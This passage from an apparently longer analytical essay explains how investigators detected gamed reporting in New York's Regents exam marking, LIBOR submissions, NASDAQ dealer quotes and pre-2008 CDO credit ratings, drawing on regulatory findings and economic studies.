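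In New York, investigators could find inflation without a second test. High-school pupils there must pass the Regents examinations to graduate. The usual pass mark was 65 out of 100, or 55 for a less demanding diploma. For many years schools marked their own pupils' papers, including essays and other answers that require judgement, and could regrade papers that scored just below the pass mark.

Regrading of this kind inflates results even if every teacher is scrupulous. A teacher who rereads a paper scored 64 may find a point that the first marker missed, but nobody rereads a paper scored 65 to check for a point too many. Over thousands of papers, regrading corrects only the errors that kept pupils below the pass mark.

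The result was a gap in the distribution of scores just below each pass mark and a heap just above it. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, used this pattern to estimate how many scores teachers had changed. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out scores close to the pass marks, and used it to estimate how many pupils would have had those scores without manipulation. The shortfall below each mark gives the number of missing scores, and the surplus above it should be about the same size, because raising a pupil's score past the mark moves that pupil from the group below to the group above.

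As a hypothetical example, suppose the curve predicts 1,000 pupils at each score from 60 to 64, but the records show only 3,000 pupils in that range instead of 5,000. If the records also show 2,000 more pupils than predicted at 65 and slightly above, markers probably raised the scores of the 2,000 missing pupils, or 40 per cent of the 5,000.

The real figure is roughly the same. The University of Michigan's summary of the study's 2016 version, *Jacob on Educational Test Score Manipulation in NBER Working Paper* (2016), reports that about 40 per cent of scores near the cut-offs were inflated. Among pupils close to the cut-offs, teachers were more likely to help the stronger ones.

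A few bad schools are unlikely to explain a rate that high. If a tenth of schools had raised every score near the pass mark, the overall rate could not have been much above 10 per cent, assuming that schools had similar numbers of pupils near the mark. To reach 40 per cent, at least four schools in ten would have had to do so every time, or many more of them some of the time. The Thomas B. Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York* quotes Dee and colleagues as saying that manipulation may have been a "cultural norm" in the state's high schools, a way of sparing pupils the consequences of a near miss.

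The curve is an assumption, because no one can observe what the scores would have been without interference. It seems safe here, because pupils who work just hard enough to pass could push more scores above 65, but they can't aim precisely enough to leave a hole at 64. The reforms provided a better test. From 2011 the state stopped schools from regrading papers near the cut-offs, and New York City moved to central marking, so teachers no longer graded their own school's exams. After these changes, the manipulation disappeared. If pupils' effort or a quirk in the exam had caused the heap, it would have remained when the markers changed.

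Dee and colleagues also used the reforms to estimate how the practice had affected pupils, by following those near the pass mark before and after the change. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10. They think score inflation helped weaker pupils who might otherwise have dropped out but hurt stronger ones, who moved on without a solid grasp of the introductory material.

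An inspector comparing New York's high schools by pass rate would have found little wrong, because most of them were giving the same help to the same sort of pupil. The researchers in Chicago and Georgia needed honest classrooms to compare with the cheating ones. Manipulation in New York could be detected even if no school stood out, because researchers could look instead at the break in scores between 64 and 65.

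## LIBOR: when most banks reported too low

New York's teachers left a gap in the scores because they were aiming at a fixed pass mark. The banks whose reports set the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, had no fixed target in 2007 and 2008, and many of them seem to have tried to stay close to each other's figures.

LIBOR was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, published it every business day for ten currencies and 15 loan periods, from overnight to a year. Lenders used it to set the interest on mortgages and company loans, and traders used it to settle derivatives. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, UK Supreme Court judge Leggatt (2025) cites a figure of well over $300 trillion for the contracts that relied on LIBOR.

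LIBOR came from a survey in which each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow "in reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. The submissions were opinions rather than records of loans. For the dollar, the BBA's agent dropped the highest four and the lowest four of the 16 submissions and averaged the remaining eight. It also published each bank's submission, so anyone with a data terminal could compare the banks the same day.

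### What discarding the extremes achieves

Suppose the 16 banks' true borrowing costs run from 5.01 to 5.16 per cent in steps of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). If all report honestly, the middle eight average 5.085 per cent. The table compares that figure with the averages under three kinds of false reporting.

| What the banks do | Published rate | Plain average of all 16 |
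|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 5.085 | 5.085 |
| One reports 50 basis points too low | 5.078 | 5.054 |
| Twelve report 30 basis points too low | 4.806 | 4.860 |
| All report 30 basis points too low | 4.785 | 4.785 |

In the second row, a bank with a true cost of 5.10 reports 4.60. The rule discards that figure, but the false report still moves another bank's 5.04 out of the bottom four and into the average. The published rate falls by 0.75 of a basis point, whereas a plain average would fall by about 3. The published rate would fall no further if the bank reported zero.

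In the last row, the published rate is the full 30 basis points too low, because every bank understates by that amount and the rule can only discard submissions that differ from the rest. In the third row, the four honest banks (here those with the fourth, eighth, twelfth and sixteenth lowest costs) have the four highest submissions, so the rule discards them all. The published rate is about 28 basis points too low, while a plain average would have been 22.5 too low. Once most of a group games its submissions, trimming fails for the same reason as the median.

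### Barclays and the parapet

The best record of what happened inside a panel bank comes from Barclays' June 2012 settlements with the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

Banks almost stopped lending to each other for longer than overnight in the second half of 2007. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), one of Barclays' submitters (the employees who chose its daily figures) wrote on 28 August that the day's dollar rates looked too low and that other banks' submissions were unrealistic. Barclays' own were among the highest. On 3 September Bloomberg reported that the bank's three-month submissions in sterling, euros and dollars were the highest of any bank, and asked what was wrong there. Barclays had also borrowed twice from the Bank of England's emergency facility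 within two weeks. Barclays, the outlier, may well have been reporting more accurately than its peers, but readers took its figures as a sign of distress.

Senior managers worried about the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to lower the rates they reported, saying Barclays should not stick its "head above the parapet". The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012) adds that the general guidance was to stay within ten basis points of the other banks, so that Barclays would be a "less noticeable outlier".

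The submitters objected, often in writing or on recorded telephone lines, so the regulators could compare some submissions with what the submitter thought at the time.

| Date | Rate the submitter would have set or paid | Rate Barclays submitted | Gap in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2007 | 5.50 | 5.30 | 20 |
| 4 December 2007 | 5.45 | 5.30 | 15 |
| 16 April 2008 | 2.98 | 2.74 | 24 |
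| 18 September 2008 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 25 |

The regulators selected these days, so the average understatement cannot be calculated from them. The December email does show that the understatement was deliberate, because the submitter warned in it that Barclays and the rest of the panel were contributing "patently false rates".

In March 2008, as the US investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, a manager at Barclays confirmed that the bank should report what everyone else was reporting. Until then it had mostly tried not to submit rates too far above the other banks'. On Friday 14 March, only one bank submitted a higher one-month dollar rate than Barclays, and none submitted a higher six-month or twelve-month rate. On Monday, eight banks submitted a higher one-month rate, five a higher six-month rate and seven a higher twelve-month rate. The change in rank is better evidence of the instruction's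 effect than the fall in Barclays' rates, since market rates may have moved over the weekend.

Even with these instructions, Barclays usually stayed near the top. The FSA calculated that Barclays' three-month dollar submission was among the highest four, or tied with one of them, on 89 per cent of occasions between September 2007 and December 2008. Lowering such a submission slightly did not change the published rate, because the rule discarded it either way. On 18 September 2008 Barclays cut its one-month figure by 25 basis points and was still 50 above the next-highest bank. The CFTC found no evidence that Barclays made these cuts to move the published rate, although some of its submissions fell in the middle eight.

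So if the published rate was much too low, the other banks were mostly responsible, and the Barclays settlements are weaker evidence about them. Barclays' staff believed that their rivals were understating their costs. According to the CFTC, one manager told a BBA official in April 2008 that Barclays was not entirely clean, and the official replied that "no one's clean-clean". Leggatt's judgment says that "some banks" understated their costs. Most banks probably did, but the evidence for this is a competitor's opinion, an official's remark and the market comparisons discussed below.

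The BBA reviewed LIBOR in the summer of 2008, after press criticism. It consulted the panel banks, among others, and reported in August that all the panel banks were confident in their submissions. The manager who responded for Barclays had himself been telling submitters to report lower rates. Asking a group's members whether the group is honest has the same defect as comparing them with one another.

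The regulators had warnings too. In a call on 17 April 2008, Barclays told the FSA that it had put its head above the parapet, "got it shot off", and put it back down. The FSA's internal audit later concluded that staff should have considered the likelihood of "lowballing", as traders called the understatement. It attributed their failure to do so partly to the distraction of the financial crisis and partly to LIBOR submissions not being a regulated activity.

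### Traders' requests, and what the Supreme Court decided

Barclays also altered submissions at the request of its derivatives traders. From 2005 they asked the submitters for higher or lower figures, depending on which would make money on their contracts that day. The CFTC (2012) treats these requests separately from the orders to submit low figures to protect the bank's reputation. The distinction matters for detection because lowballing pushed submissions down for many months, whereas traders wanted the rate up on some days and down on others, usually by very little.

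Leggatt gives an example from Deutsche Bank in November 2005. A trading supervisor wanted a higher one-month dollar rate because his desk was due to receive payments on about $15 billion of contracts. The submitter, who had been leaning towards 4.29 per cent, put in 4.295. The other seven of the middle eight submissions were all 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063. On $15 billion, that increase was worth about $7,800 for the month. No one comparing the banks' submissions would have noticed half a basis point, and an investigator would have needed the emails or the trading book to understand it.

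The famous criminal cases concerned this second kind of conduct. English juries convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, in 2015, and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, in 2019. Hayes had tried to influence LIBOR, and Palombo its euro equivalent, EURIBOR. In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions because the judges had misdirected the juries. The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that a submission that took any account of commercial advantage could not, as a matter of law, be a genuine answer. The Court held that whether a submission reflected the submitter's real opinion was a question of fact for the jury.

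Leggatt wrote that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted the two men. The court did not find that they were innocent, or that banks could submit whatever suited their trades. The appeals did not concern lowballing. In 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more former Barclays employees, as Arab News' *London court quashes five more UK rate-rigging convictions* reports. The Serious Fraud Office did not oppose those appeals, but it was contesting one by Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty.

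Part of the judgment bears on the understatement. Leggatt explains that on most days a bank could honestly submit any rate within a range, and that the range was wider when few banks were lending. A submission 10 basis points below the rate on a bank's latest loan might therefore be honest. This makes the submitters' emails much stronger evidence than any statistic, because they record that the submitter's opinion differed from the rate submitted, but in 2008 outsiders had only the statistics.

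### Comparing submissions with other borrowing costs

In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal article *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* compared the panel banks' submissions with the price of credit default swaps. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, so a higher premium means investors think the borrower is riskier. The newspaper used these premiums to estimate the rate each bank should have been paying in early 2008 to borrow dollars for three months.

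The two measures had moved together until late January and then diverged. Citigroup's submissions averaged about 0.87 percentage points below the estimate, and those of WestLB, HBOS, JPMorgan Chase and UBS were also well below it. Over the first four months of the year, the 16 banks' reported rates stayed on average within a range of only 0.06 percentage points, although default insurance prices indicated large differences in risk between them. The newspaper said its analysis did not prove that any bank was lying.

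That caution was reasonable because default insurance usually covers a longer period than three months, and its price rises when sellers become scarce, even if the bank's own risk hasn't changed. A bank with plenty of retail deposits might also not have needed to pay the rates nervous lenders were asking. The evidence is better for the direction of the gap than for its size, so 0.87 is not a reliable measure of how much Citigroup understated its costs.

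The main reply at the time was that the market had dried up. If no one is making three-month loans, a bank has no transaction to report and can only guess. A Barclays manager asked the FSA in March 2008 "what is the right LIBOR?" when only odd transactions were taking place. *Interbank Rate Fixings During the Recent Turmoil* (Gyntelberg and Wooldridge, 2008), written for the Bank for International Settlements, attributed the strange behaviour of interbank benchmarks mainly to poor liquidity. The International Monetary Fund's October 2008 *Global Financial Stability Report* still judged dollar LIBOR an accurate measure of what a typical creditworthy bank paid to borrow.

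Illiquidity made the submissions uncertain, but it is a poor explanation for why they were low. Honest guesses should include some that are too high and some that are too low, and they should spread out as guessing gets harder. Illiquidity also doesn't explain the cases in which Barclays had a market price to go on. On 29 November 2007, for example, Barclays saw an offer in the market at 5.60 per cent and submitted 5.30.

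Later work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used data closer to actual borrowing. Kuo, Skeie and Vickery (2012), in *A Comparison of Libor to Other Measures of Bank Borrowing Costs*, relied mainly on two sources. The first was loans between banks, which they inferred from records of the Fedwire payment system by matching a payment from one bank to another with a slightly larger payment back some weeks later. The second was banks' bids for loans that the Federal Reserve auctioned during the crisis. The auctioned loans required collateral, so they should have been cheaper than the unsecured borrowing that LIBOR described. A bank that bid above its own LIBOR submission may therefore have reported too low a rate.

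LIBOR broadly tracked these other measures but tended to be lower than them when the market was under most stress. That is consistent with banks understating their rates, though Kuo, Skeie and Vickery did not claim to have proved it. Matching payments can wrongly count other transfers as loans, the loans took place at various times of day, and a bank might bid high at an auction to make sure it gets funds. Still, the payment records, the auction bids and the default insurance have different weaknesses, and all three suggest that LIBOR was too low.

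### Submissions near the discard point

Snider and Youle (2010), in *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?*, looked at where submissions fell within the panel. They argued that banks trying to lower the published rate should bunch around the fourth-lowest submission, because the trimming rule discards the lowest four. Such a bank gains by reducing its submission until it reaches that boundary, but going lower only makes it look odd.

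Snider and Youle found such bunching in the dollar panel, and also found that the banks' submissions didn't follow the order of their risk. Citigroup, for example, submitted slightly lower rates than the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi although its default insurance cost much more. Illiquidity explains the bunching less well than it explains a low average. Submitters with no trades to guide them might copy the previous day's published rate, which would put them in the middle of the panel, but they have no obvious reason to gather at its lower cut-off.

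The reason for the bunching is less settled. Snider and Youle thought the banks wanted to profit from contracts tied to LIBOR. If so, the bunching is evidence of a trading motive and not of the fear of publicity recorded at Barclays. But a cautious submitter who wanted the bank to look healthy without reporting the lowest rate on the panel might also submit a rate near the fourth-lowest. A bank could have had both motives, and we can't tell from the submissions alone how much each contributed.

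### Too little spread

The other statistical warning was that the submissions were too similar. Economists had already used low variation to look for cartels, because members who have agreed on a price are slow to change it when costs change. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues studied bids to supply frozen perch to the US military before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16 per cent and its standard deviation more than tripled.

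*Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) applied related tests to the banks' daily one-month dollar submissions from January 2007 to May 2008. The submissions were almost identical until early August 2007, when the crisis began, and then spread out. The paper calls some of the earlier patterns questionable but concludes that the evidence as a whole does not point to material manipulation of the one-month rate.

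Low dispersion does not by itself prove lowballing, since the submissions were most alike before the period in which Barclays' managers ordered its rates down. An innocent explanation for the early similarity is that all the large banks could borrow at nearly the same price in a calm market. In the Deutsche Bank example, which comes from such a market, the only submission in the middle eight that differed was the one a trader had asked for.

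A small change to the arithmetic of common gaming shows what a low-dispersion test can detect. Let *c*ᵢ be a bank's true borrowing cost and *c̄* the panel's average. Suppose every bank understates by a common amount *G* and also reports only a fraction *λ* of its difference from the average:

*y*ᵢ = *c̄* − *G* + *λ*(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)

The standard deviation of the reports is then *λ* times the standard deviation of the true costs, and *G* has no effect on it. If every bank subtracts 30 basis points from its true cost, *λ* is 1 and the spread looks normal. If banks move their reports towards one another, as Barclays did, *λ* falls and the spread shrinks. A test for low dispersion can therefore catch banks that herd, but not banks that all lower their reports by the same amount.

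An investigator can detect even the herding only if they know roughly how much the banks' true borrowing costs differ. Reports with a standard deviation of 5 basis points are unremarkable if the standard deviation of true costs is also 5, but very suspicious if it is 20. In early 2008 that information came from the default insurance market, where prices varied much more between banks than the banks' own reports did.

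### The missing odd eighths

A cleaner case of suspicious similarity had appeared more than a decade earlier on NASDAQ, then a US stock market in which competing dealers posted their own buying and selling prices. They quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 1991 quotes for 100 actively traded stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used prices ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Using only even eighths kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is the investor's cost of trading, at 25 cents or more.

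Comparing dealers in the same stock would have revealed nothing, because they all had the same habit. Christie and Schultz instead compared them with 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges, where traders used the whole range of eighths. Trading volume and the other usual causes of wide gaps did not explain the difference. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding tacitly but did not claim to have shown it. A shared convention can also arise without agreement.

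After newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest stocks, including Microsoft and Amgen, abruptly began quoting odd eighths. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that investors' trading costs in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers' own costs of handling Microsoft shares can't have changed that much overnight, so the drop counts against the idea that avoiding odd eighths was a harmless convention.

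### When similarity is suspicious

Similar results are evidence of gaming when there is independent reason to expect them to differ. The NASDAQ dealers' quotes lacked fractions that traders in comparable stocks used every day. The LIBOR banks reported nearly equal borrowing costs in early 2008, while investors were charging very different premiums to insure their debts. In Potters and colleagues' experiment, the pairs with more inflated costs also had costs that agreed more closely.

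Actors may innocently report similar figures because they really are alike, as banks can be in a calm market, or because they rely on the same information. Shared information was common at LIBOR, where submitters listened to the same brokers and could see the previous day's figures. Either situation can look like herding until conditions change. An investigator can test for herding by checking whether reports diverge when they should, such as during a crisis that hits some banks harder than others. Even then, reports based on shared information may stay similar without any intent to deceive, because a broker's quote can be out of date for everyone at once. The published rate would still be wrong, so an investigator who finds no conspiracy has reason to check it against actual loans. The CFTC's settlement similarly required Barclays to give its own transactions the greatest weight in future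 submissions.

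## Credit ratings before 2008: the same AAA from models that disagreed

A bank on the LIBOR panel could see its rivals' figures every day and move its own towards them. Something similar seems to have happened before 2008 at the two largest credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). Their assumptions were often far apart, but both gave the top grade, AAA, to nearly all of the same securities, so an investor who compared their published ratings saw only agreement.

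A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale starts at AAA and runs down through AA, A and BBB, with finer steps called notches, and BBB− or better counts as investment grade. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) explain in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that ratings affect how much capital banks and insurers must hold and which securities pension funds may buy. Investors rely on these ratings, but the issuer of the rated security usually pays the agency.

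### How a pool of risky loans became mostly AAA

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds held by a company that exists only for that purpose. The company pays for the pool by selling its own notes in layers called tranches. Investors in the bottom tranche take the first losses, and those in the top tranche lose nothing until the tranches below are wiped out. If the top tranche makes up 80 per cent of the deal, the pool has to lose more than 20 per cent before its holders lose anything. A pool of mediocre loans can therefore support a large and apparently very safe top tranche. In structured finance, the wider market of securities built this way, 70 to 85 per cent of a typical deal carried a AAA rating.

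The size of the AAA tranche depends mainly on the assumed probability that a loan in the pool will default and the assumed correlation between defaults, meaning how far the loans tend to fail together. The example below divides a pool into equal blocks. The loans within a block all default or all repay, and each block defaults independently of the others, so fewer blocks mean more correlation. Defaulting loans repay nothing, and a tranche counts as AAA if it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of any loss. The agencies' standards were more elaborate. The table gives the largest possible AAA tranche as a percentage of the pool.

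| Default probability | 100 blocks | 20 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 87 | 75 | 60 |
| 10 per cent | 80 | 65 | 50 |

The average loss is the same across each row. Correlation changes only how widely losses spread around that average, but that spread is what matters to the holder of the top tranche. On a $1 billion pool, a banker who persuades an agency to assume 20 blocks instead of 10 can sell $150 million more in AAA notes.

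Moody's method worked much like this example. As Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) describe it in a draft of *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, the agency replaced the real pool with a smaller number of independent assets, called the diversity score. With a diversity score of *D* and a default probability of *p*, the chance of exactly *j* defaults is

[*D*! / (*j*!(*D* − *j*)!)] × *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᴰ⁻ʲ

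Moody's used the binomial expansion technique, which multiplied the probability of each possible number of defaults by the loss the tranche would suffer with that many defaults. It added up the results to get an expected loss, then looked up the corresponding rating in a table.

S&P instead simulated the pool many times, giving the assets values that moved partly together, and recorded how much of the pool defaulted in each run. It used the results to set a scenario default rate, which the pool would almost never exceed. If that rate is 30 per cent for a AAA rating, the model supports a AAA tranche of up to 70 per cent of the pool. S&P then checked whether the deal's cash flows could withstand that many defaults, since interest from the surviving loans can cover some of the losses.

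The two methods also measured different things. Moody's estimated a tranche's expected loss and S&P estimated its probability of default, so there was no particular reason for the methods to produce AAA tranches of the same size.

### Different assumptions behind the same grade

In a revised version of their paper, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) examined the CDOs that Bloomberg listed for 1997 to 2007. The sample contains 2,790 deals with about $1.8 trillion of AAA notes. Of the AAA capital with a rating from either Moody's or S&P, 84.7 per cent had a rating from both. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3 per cent of the capital. Moody's alone gave AAA to 2.8 per cent, and S&P alone to 0.9 per cent.

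For 716 of the deals, Griffin and colleagues could also compare the agencies' assumptions. They took these mostly from the first surveillance reports, which the agencies issue to update investors after a sale. The agencies' default probabilities for the same pool differed by 30.3 per cent on average, and their default correlations by 57.2 per cent.

These gaps could have offset each other, for instance if the agency with the higher default probability had always assumed a lower correlation. To check, Griffin and colleagues ran both sets of assumptions through their replica of S&P's model. The resulting AAA tranches differed in size by an average of 6.0 per cent of the deal, and by more than 5 per cent in about four deals out of nine. The paper's headline figure of 10.5 per cent expresses the disagreement relative to the modelled default rate. A junior tranche might make up only 2 to 5 per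 cent of a CDO, so a gap of 6 per cent could decide whether a whole tranche deserved its grade. Moody's made the more lenient assumptions in 63 per cent of the deals.

Griffin and colleagues also ran each agency's assumptions through a replica of its own model. The AAA tranches still differed widely in size, so differences between the models did not cancel out the differences in assumptions. Under their own models, the two agencies should often have approved different amounts of AAA, but they nearly always approved the same amount.

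### Shopping and catering

Economists distinguish two ways an issuer's choice of agency can inflate ratings. In rating shopping, the issuer approaches several agencies and publishes only the ratings it likes. Ratings can then be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's opinion is right on average but has an independent error with a standard deviation of one notch. If an issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher rating, that rating will be 0.56 notches too high on average, or 0.85 if it asks three. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, an issuer could hide an unwanted rating by paying a small fee to end the contract.

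In rating catering, the agency itself relaxes its standards to win or keep the business. The two are connected, because an agency has little reason to cater unless issuers can go elsewhere. But they leave different traces. An issuer that publishes the ratings of both Moody's and S&P has not picked the better of the two, so shopping between them can't explain inflation in the large majority of AAA notes that carried both. (The issuer might still have dropped a lower rating from Fitch, the third and smallest of the main agencies.)

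Two former managing directors at Moody's described the pressure on them to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In testimony that Griffin and colleagues cite, Eric Kolchinsky said that he could refuse only one especially questionable deal while he ran the team for CDOs of asset-backed securities. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said that bankers readily threatened to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on a disputed point. Bankers could also tell one agency about the other's preliminary results, so analysts at Moody's and S&P didn't need to talk to learn each other's positions.

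Griffin and colleagues looked for the effect of this pressure in what they call adjustments, the actual size of the AAA tranche minus the size the agency's own model supports. Suppose Moody's model supports a AAA tranche of 80 per cent and S&P's only 70. If the banker proposes 80, S&P can refuse and probably lose the deal, or approve 80, which is an adjustment of 10 percentage points.

With other features of the deals held constant, S&P adjusted upwards by about 7 points for every 10 points by which its model fell short of Moody's. Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5 points for every 10 by which its model fell short of S&P's. Both agencies let analysts use judgement, for example about the quality of a CDO's manager, so adjustments were not improper in themselves. But judgement about a manager should not depend on how lenient a competitor's model is.

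S&P's adjustments followed Moody's upwards when Moody's was more lenient, but they also followed Moody's downwards, though less strongly, when S&P's own model was more lenient. A wish to avoid losing business would explain only the upward adjustments. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers usually designed deals to fit Moody's model, which would have left S&P approving smaller AAA tranches than its own model supported. Actual tranche sizes fit this explanation, since they differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points from what Moody's model implied and 8.4 points from what S&P's implied. It is also possible that S&P was using information outside its model that happened to point the same way as Moody's assumptions.

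Later downgrades help to separate these explanations. The adjusted deals did worse than others, which should not have happened if the adjustments had reflected useful information that the models lacked. In the simplest version of the test, an increase of one standard deviation in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a more severe S&P downgrade by 93 per cent. For Moody's, the figure was 32 per cent.

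The original disagreements also resurfaced once the notes were sold and the main fee paid, when the agencies had less reason to match each other. Where S&P had originally judged a pool to be riskier than Moody's had, it later tended to downgrade the deal further than Moody's did. In most versions of this test, the odds of this rose by about 20 per cent for each standard deviation of disagreement, although in one version the effect was not statistically significant. Griffin and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every other explanation, but catering would explain why two agencies disagreed about a pool, agreed on its grade, and then returned to their first disagreement, and it is hard to see what else would.

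### Whether a second AAA was worth having

Investors took a second AAA rating as reassurance. Griffin and colleagues found that deals rated by only one of the two agencies paid about 5 basis points more interest on their AAA notes, or 4 in a smaller sample with full price data. The average deal had $547 million of AAA notes, so 4 basis points over seven years come to about $1.5 million. An S&P fee schedule that the agency prepared for the US Senate suggests that rating a deal of this size cost about $500,000. The second rating therefore saved more in interest than it cost, even though it looks redundant.

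The reassurance was misplaced. The odds of an event of default were 0.37 times as high for single-rated deals as for those rated by both Moody's and S&P, after allowing for the year, the type of collateral and the interest rate at issue. An event of default is a breach of a deal's written terms, such as a missed interest payment, so it is a more objective measure than a change of rating. S&P also downgraded deals less often when it had rated them without Moody's. Deals that Moody's had rated without S&P showed no clear difference in later downgrades.

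The finding depends heavily on deals from 2006 and 2007. Among earlier deals, the two groups did about equally well, or the dual-rated ones did slightly better. For the worst outcome, a AAA tranche falling to the bottom of the scale, the paper's appendix shows no significant difference. The single-rated group is also small, at about 11 per cent of AAA tranches. A second rating did not necessarily damage a deal, since issuers may have sought two ratings for their weaker products because those needed the most help to sell.

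Benmelech and Dlugosz reached the opposite result, as the comparison below shows.

| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securities studied | 30,499 securities held inside 534 CDOs | AAA tranches of 2,790 CDOs |
| Followed until | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Finding after controls | Single-rated securities more likely to be downgraded | Single-rated deals less likely to default |

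In the main version of Benmelech and Dlugosz's analysis, having only one rating raised the chance of a downgrade by 6.1 percentage points. Ratings shopping would produce this pattern, since a lone rating may be the only flattering one the issuer could find. They also describe S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt, which assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Critics at Wachovia Securities called that assumption outdated and implausible. In December 2005 S&P updated its criteria and placed 35 tranches from 18 deals under review, and 14 of those deals were rated only by S&P.

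Their statistical result is weaker evidence than the example. In the raw figures, downgrades were more common among securities with more ratings, at 12.8 per cent for those with one rating, 16.2 per cent for two and 21.8 per cent for three. The extra risk of a single rating appears only after they control for the type of security and its year of issue. Such controls are sensible, because the types differed greatly in risk and in number of ratings, but the conclusion depends on having chosen the right controls.

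Timing probably explains part of the conflict. Moody's made 8,109 downgrades of structured securities in 2007 and another 36,880 in 2008 up to 22 September, so a study that stopped in January 2008 missed most of the collapse. The two studies also looked at different securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the mortgage securities and other assets that went into CDOs, while Griffin and colleagues followed the notes that the CDOs sold. When Griffin and colleagues limited their sample to CDOs of asset-backed securities, the type whose underlying assets Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, single-rated deals still did better. Both results could be right if issuers shopped for ratings on some of the underlying assets and the agencies catered to issuers when rating the CDO notes.

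Neither study attributes the whole collapse to ratings shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that more than 80 per cent of the securities in their sample had at least two ratings. They point out that two agencies may both be lenient if the issuer can threaten to drop either one.

### An error that both agencies shared

Catering can explain why the grades matched, but it seems too small to explain how badly they failed. After allowing for cash flows, the average adjustment in Griffin and colleagues' data was 3.4 per cent of the deal at S&P and 2.1 per cent at Moody's. By contrast, the average structured-finance downgrade by Moody's in 2008 was 5.6 notches, and 31 per cent of that year's downgrades hit AAA tranches. (The share of tranches affected is uncertain. Benmelech and Dlugosz give it as 6.7 per cent of 442,908 rated tranches, but elsewhere they count only 111,988 outstanding that January,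 which would make it 26 per cent.)

Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on a mistake in the models, which did not allow enough for defaults across the whole economy at once. An appendix to their paper sets out the mathematics. Suppose that the default probability *p* is the same for every mortgage in a pool but depends on the state of the economy, with an average of *p̄*. Once the state of the economy is known, the mortgages default independently. In a pool of *n* mortgages, the variance of the share that default is

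*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × Var(*p*)

The first term comes from bad luck on individual loans and shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The second comes from the economy and approaches Var(*p*), so adding more mortgages doesn't diversify it away.

A small chance of a slump can make a AAA tranche much riskier. In the earlier table, 100 independent loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, supported a AAA tranche of 80 per cent, which had about a 0.08 per cent chance of loss. Suppose instead there is a 5 per cent chance of a slump in which 48 per cent of the loans default, and that otherwise 8 per cent do. The average default rate is still 10 per cent, and the correlation between any two loans is only about 0.08. But the chance that losses reach the AAA tranche is now about 5 per cent, roughly 60 times higher.

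CDOs of asset-backed securities were especially exposed to this mistake. Their pools consisted of tranches of other deals, and in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample about 70 per cent of the average pool was securities backed by home loans. Another 19 per cent was other CDOs, which were also full of housing debt. About three quarters came from 2005 and 2006. By February 2009 these CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion that financial institutions had written off in the crisis.

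At least a few specialists had anticipated the problem. In a 2003 textbook quoted by Benmelech and Dlugosz, van Deventer and Imai argued that practitioners' models ignored the link between economy-wide shocks and individual defaults. Moody's adopted newer methods for many structured products from 2004, partly because pools had become so concentrated in mortgages. But Arturo Cifuentes, a CDO analyst, told a Senate committee in April 2008 that by his rough calculation the newer assumptions were more relaxed than the old ones, though he said this was not conclusive. Benmelech and Dlugosz call the evidence for their explanation anecdotal, so it is better supported as a general account of the failure than as a measurement of how much each agency underestimated risk.

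In the arithmetic of common gaming, the gap between the two agencies' correlations was a difference in *d*ᵢ, and an underestimate that both made was part of *G*. By comparing the two sets of assumptions, an investor could have learned that nobody knew the right correlation very precisely, but not that both correlations were too low.

CDO ratings are therefore an imperfect precedent for a market in which everyone uses the same model. Moody's and S&P had separately built models that disagreed about most deals, and commercial pressure brought the published grades together. The agencies' error about the wider economy is a closer parallel to a shared tool, or to AI models that make correlated errors, because neither agency had to copy the other to make it. But that error may not have been entirely independent either, since Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that competition could have led each agency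 to build a model that would produce high ratings cheaply.

### What an outsider could have compared

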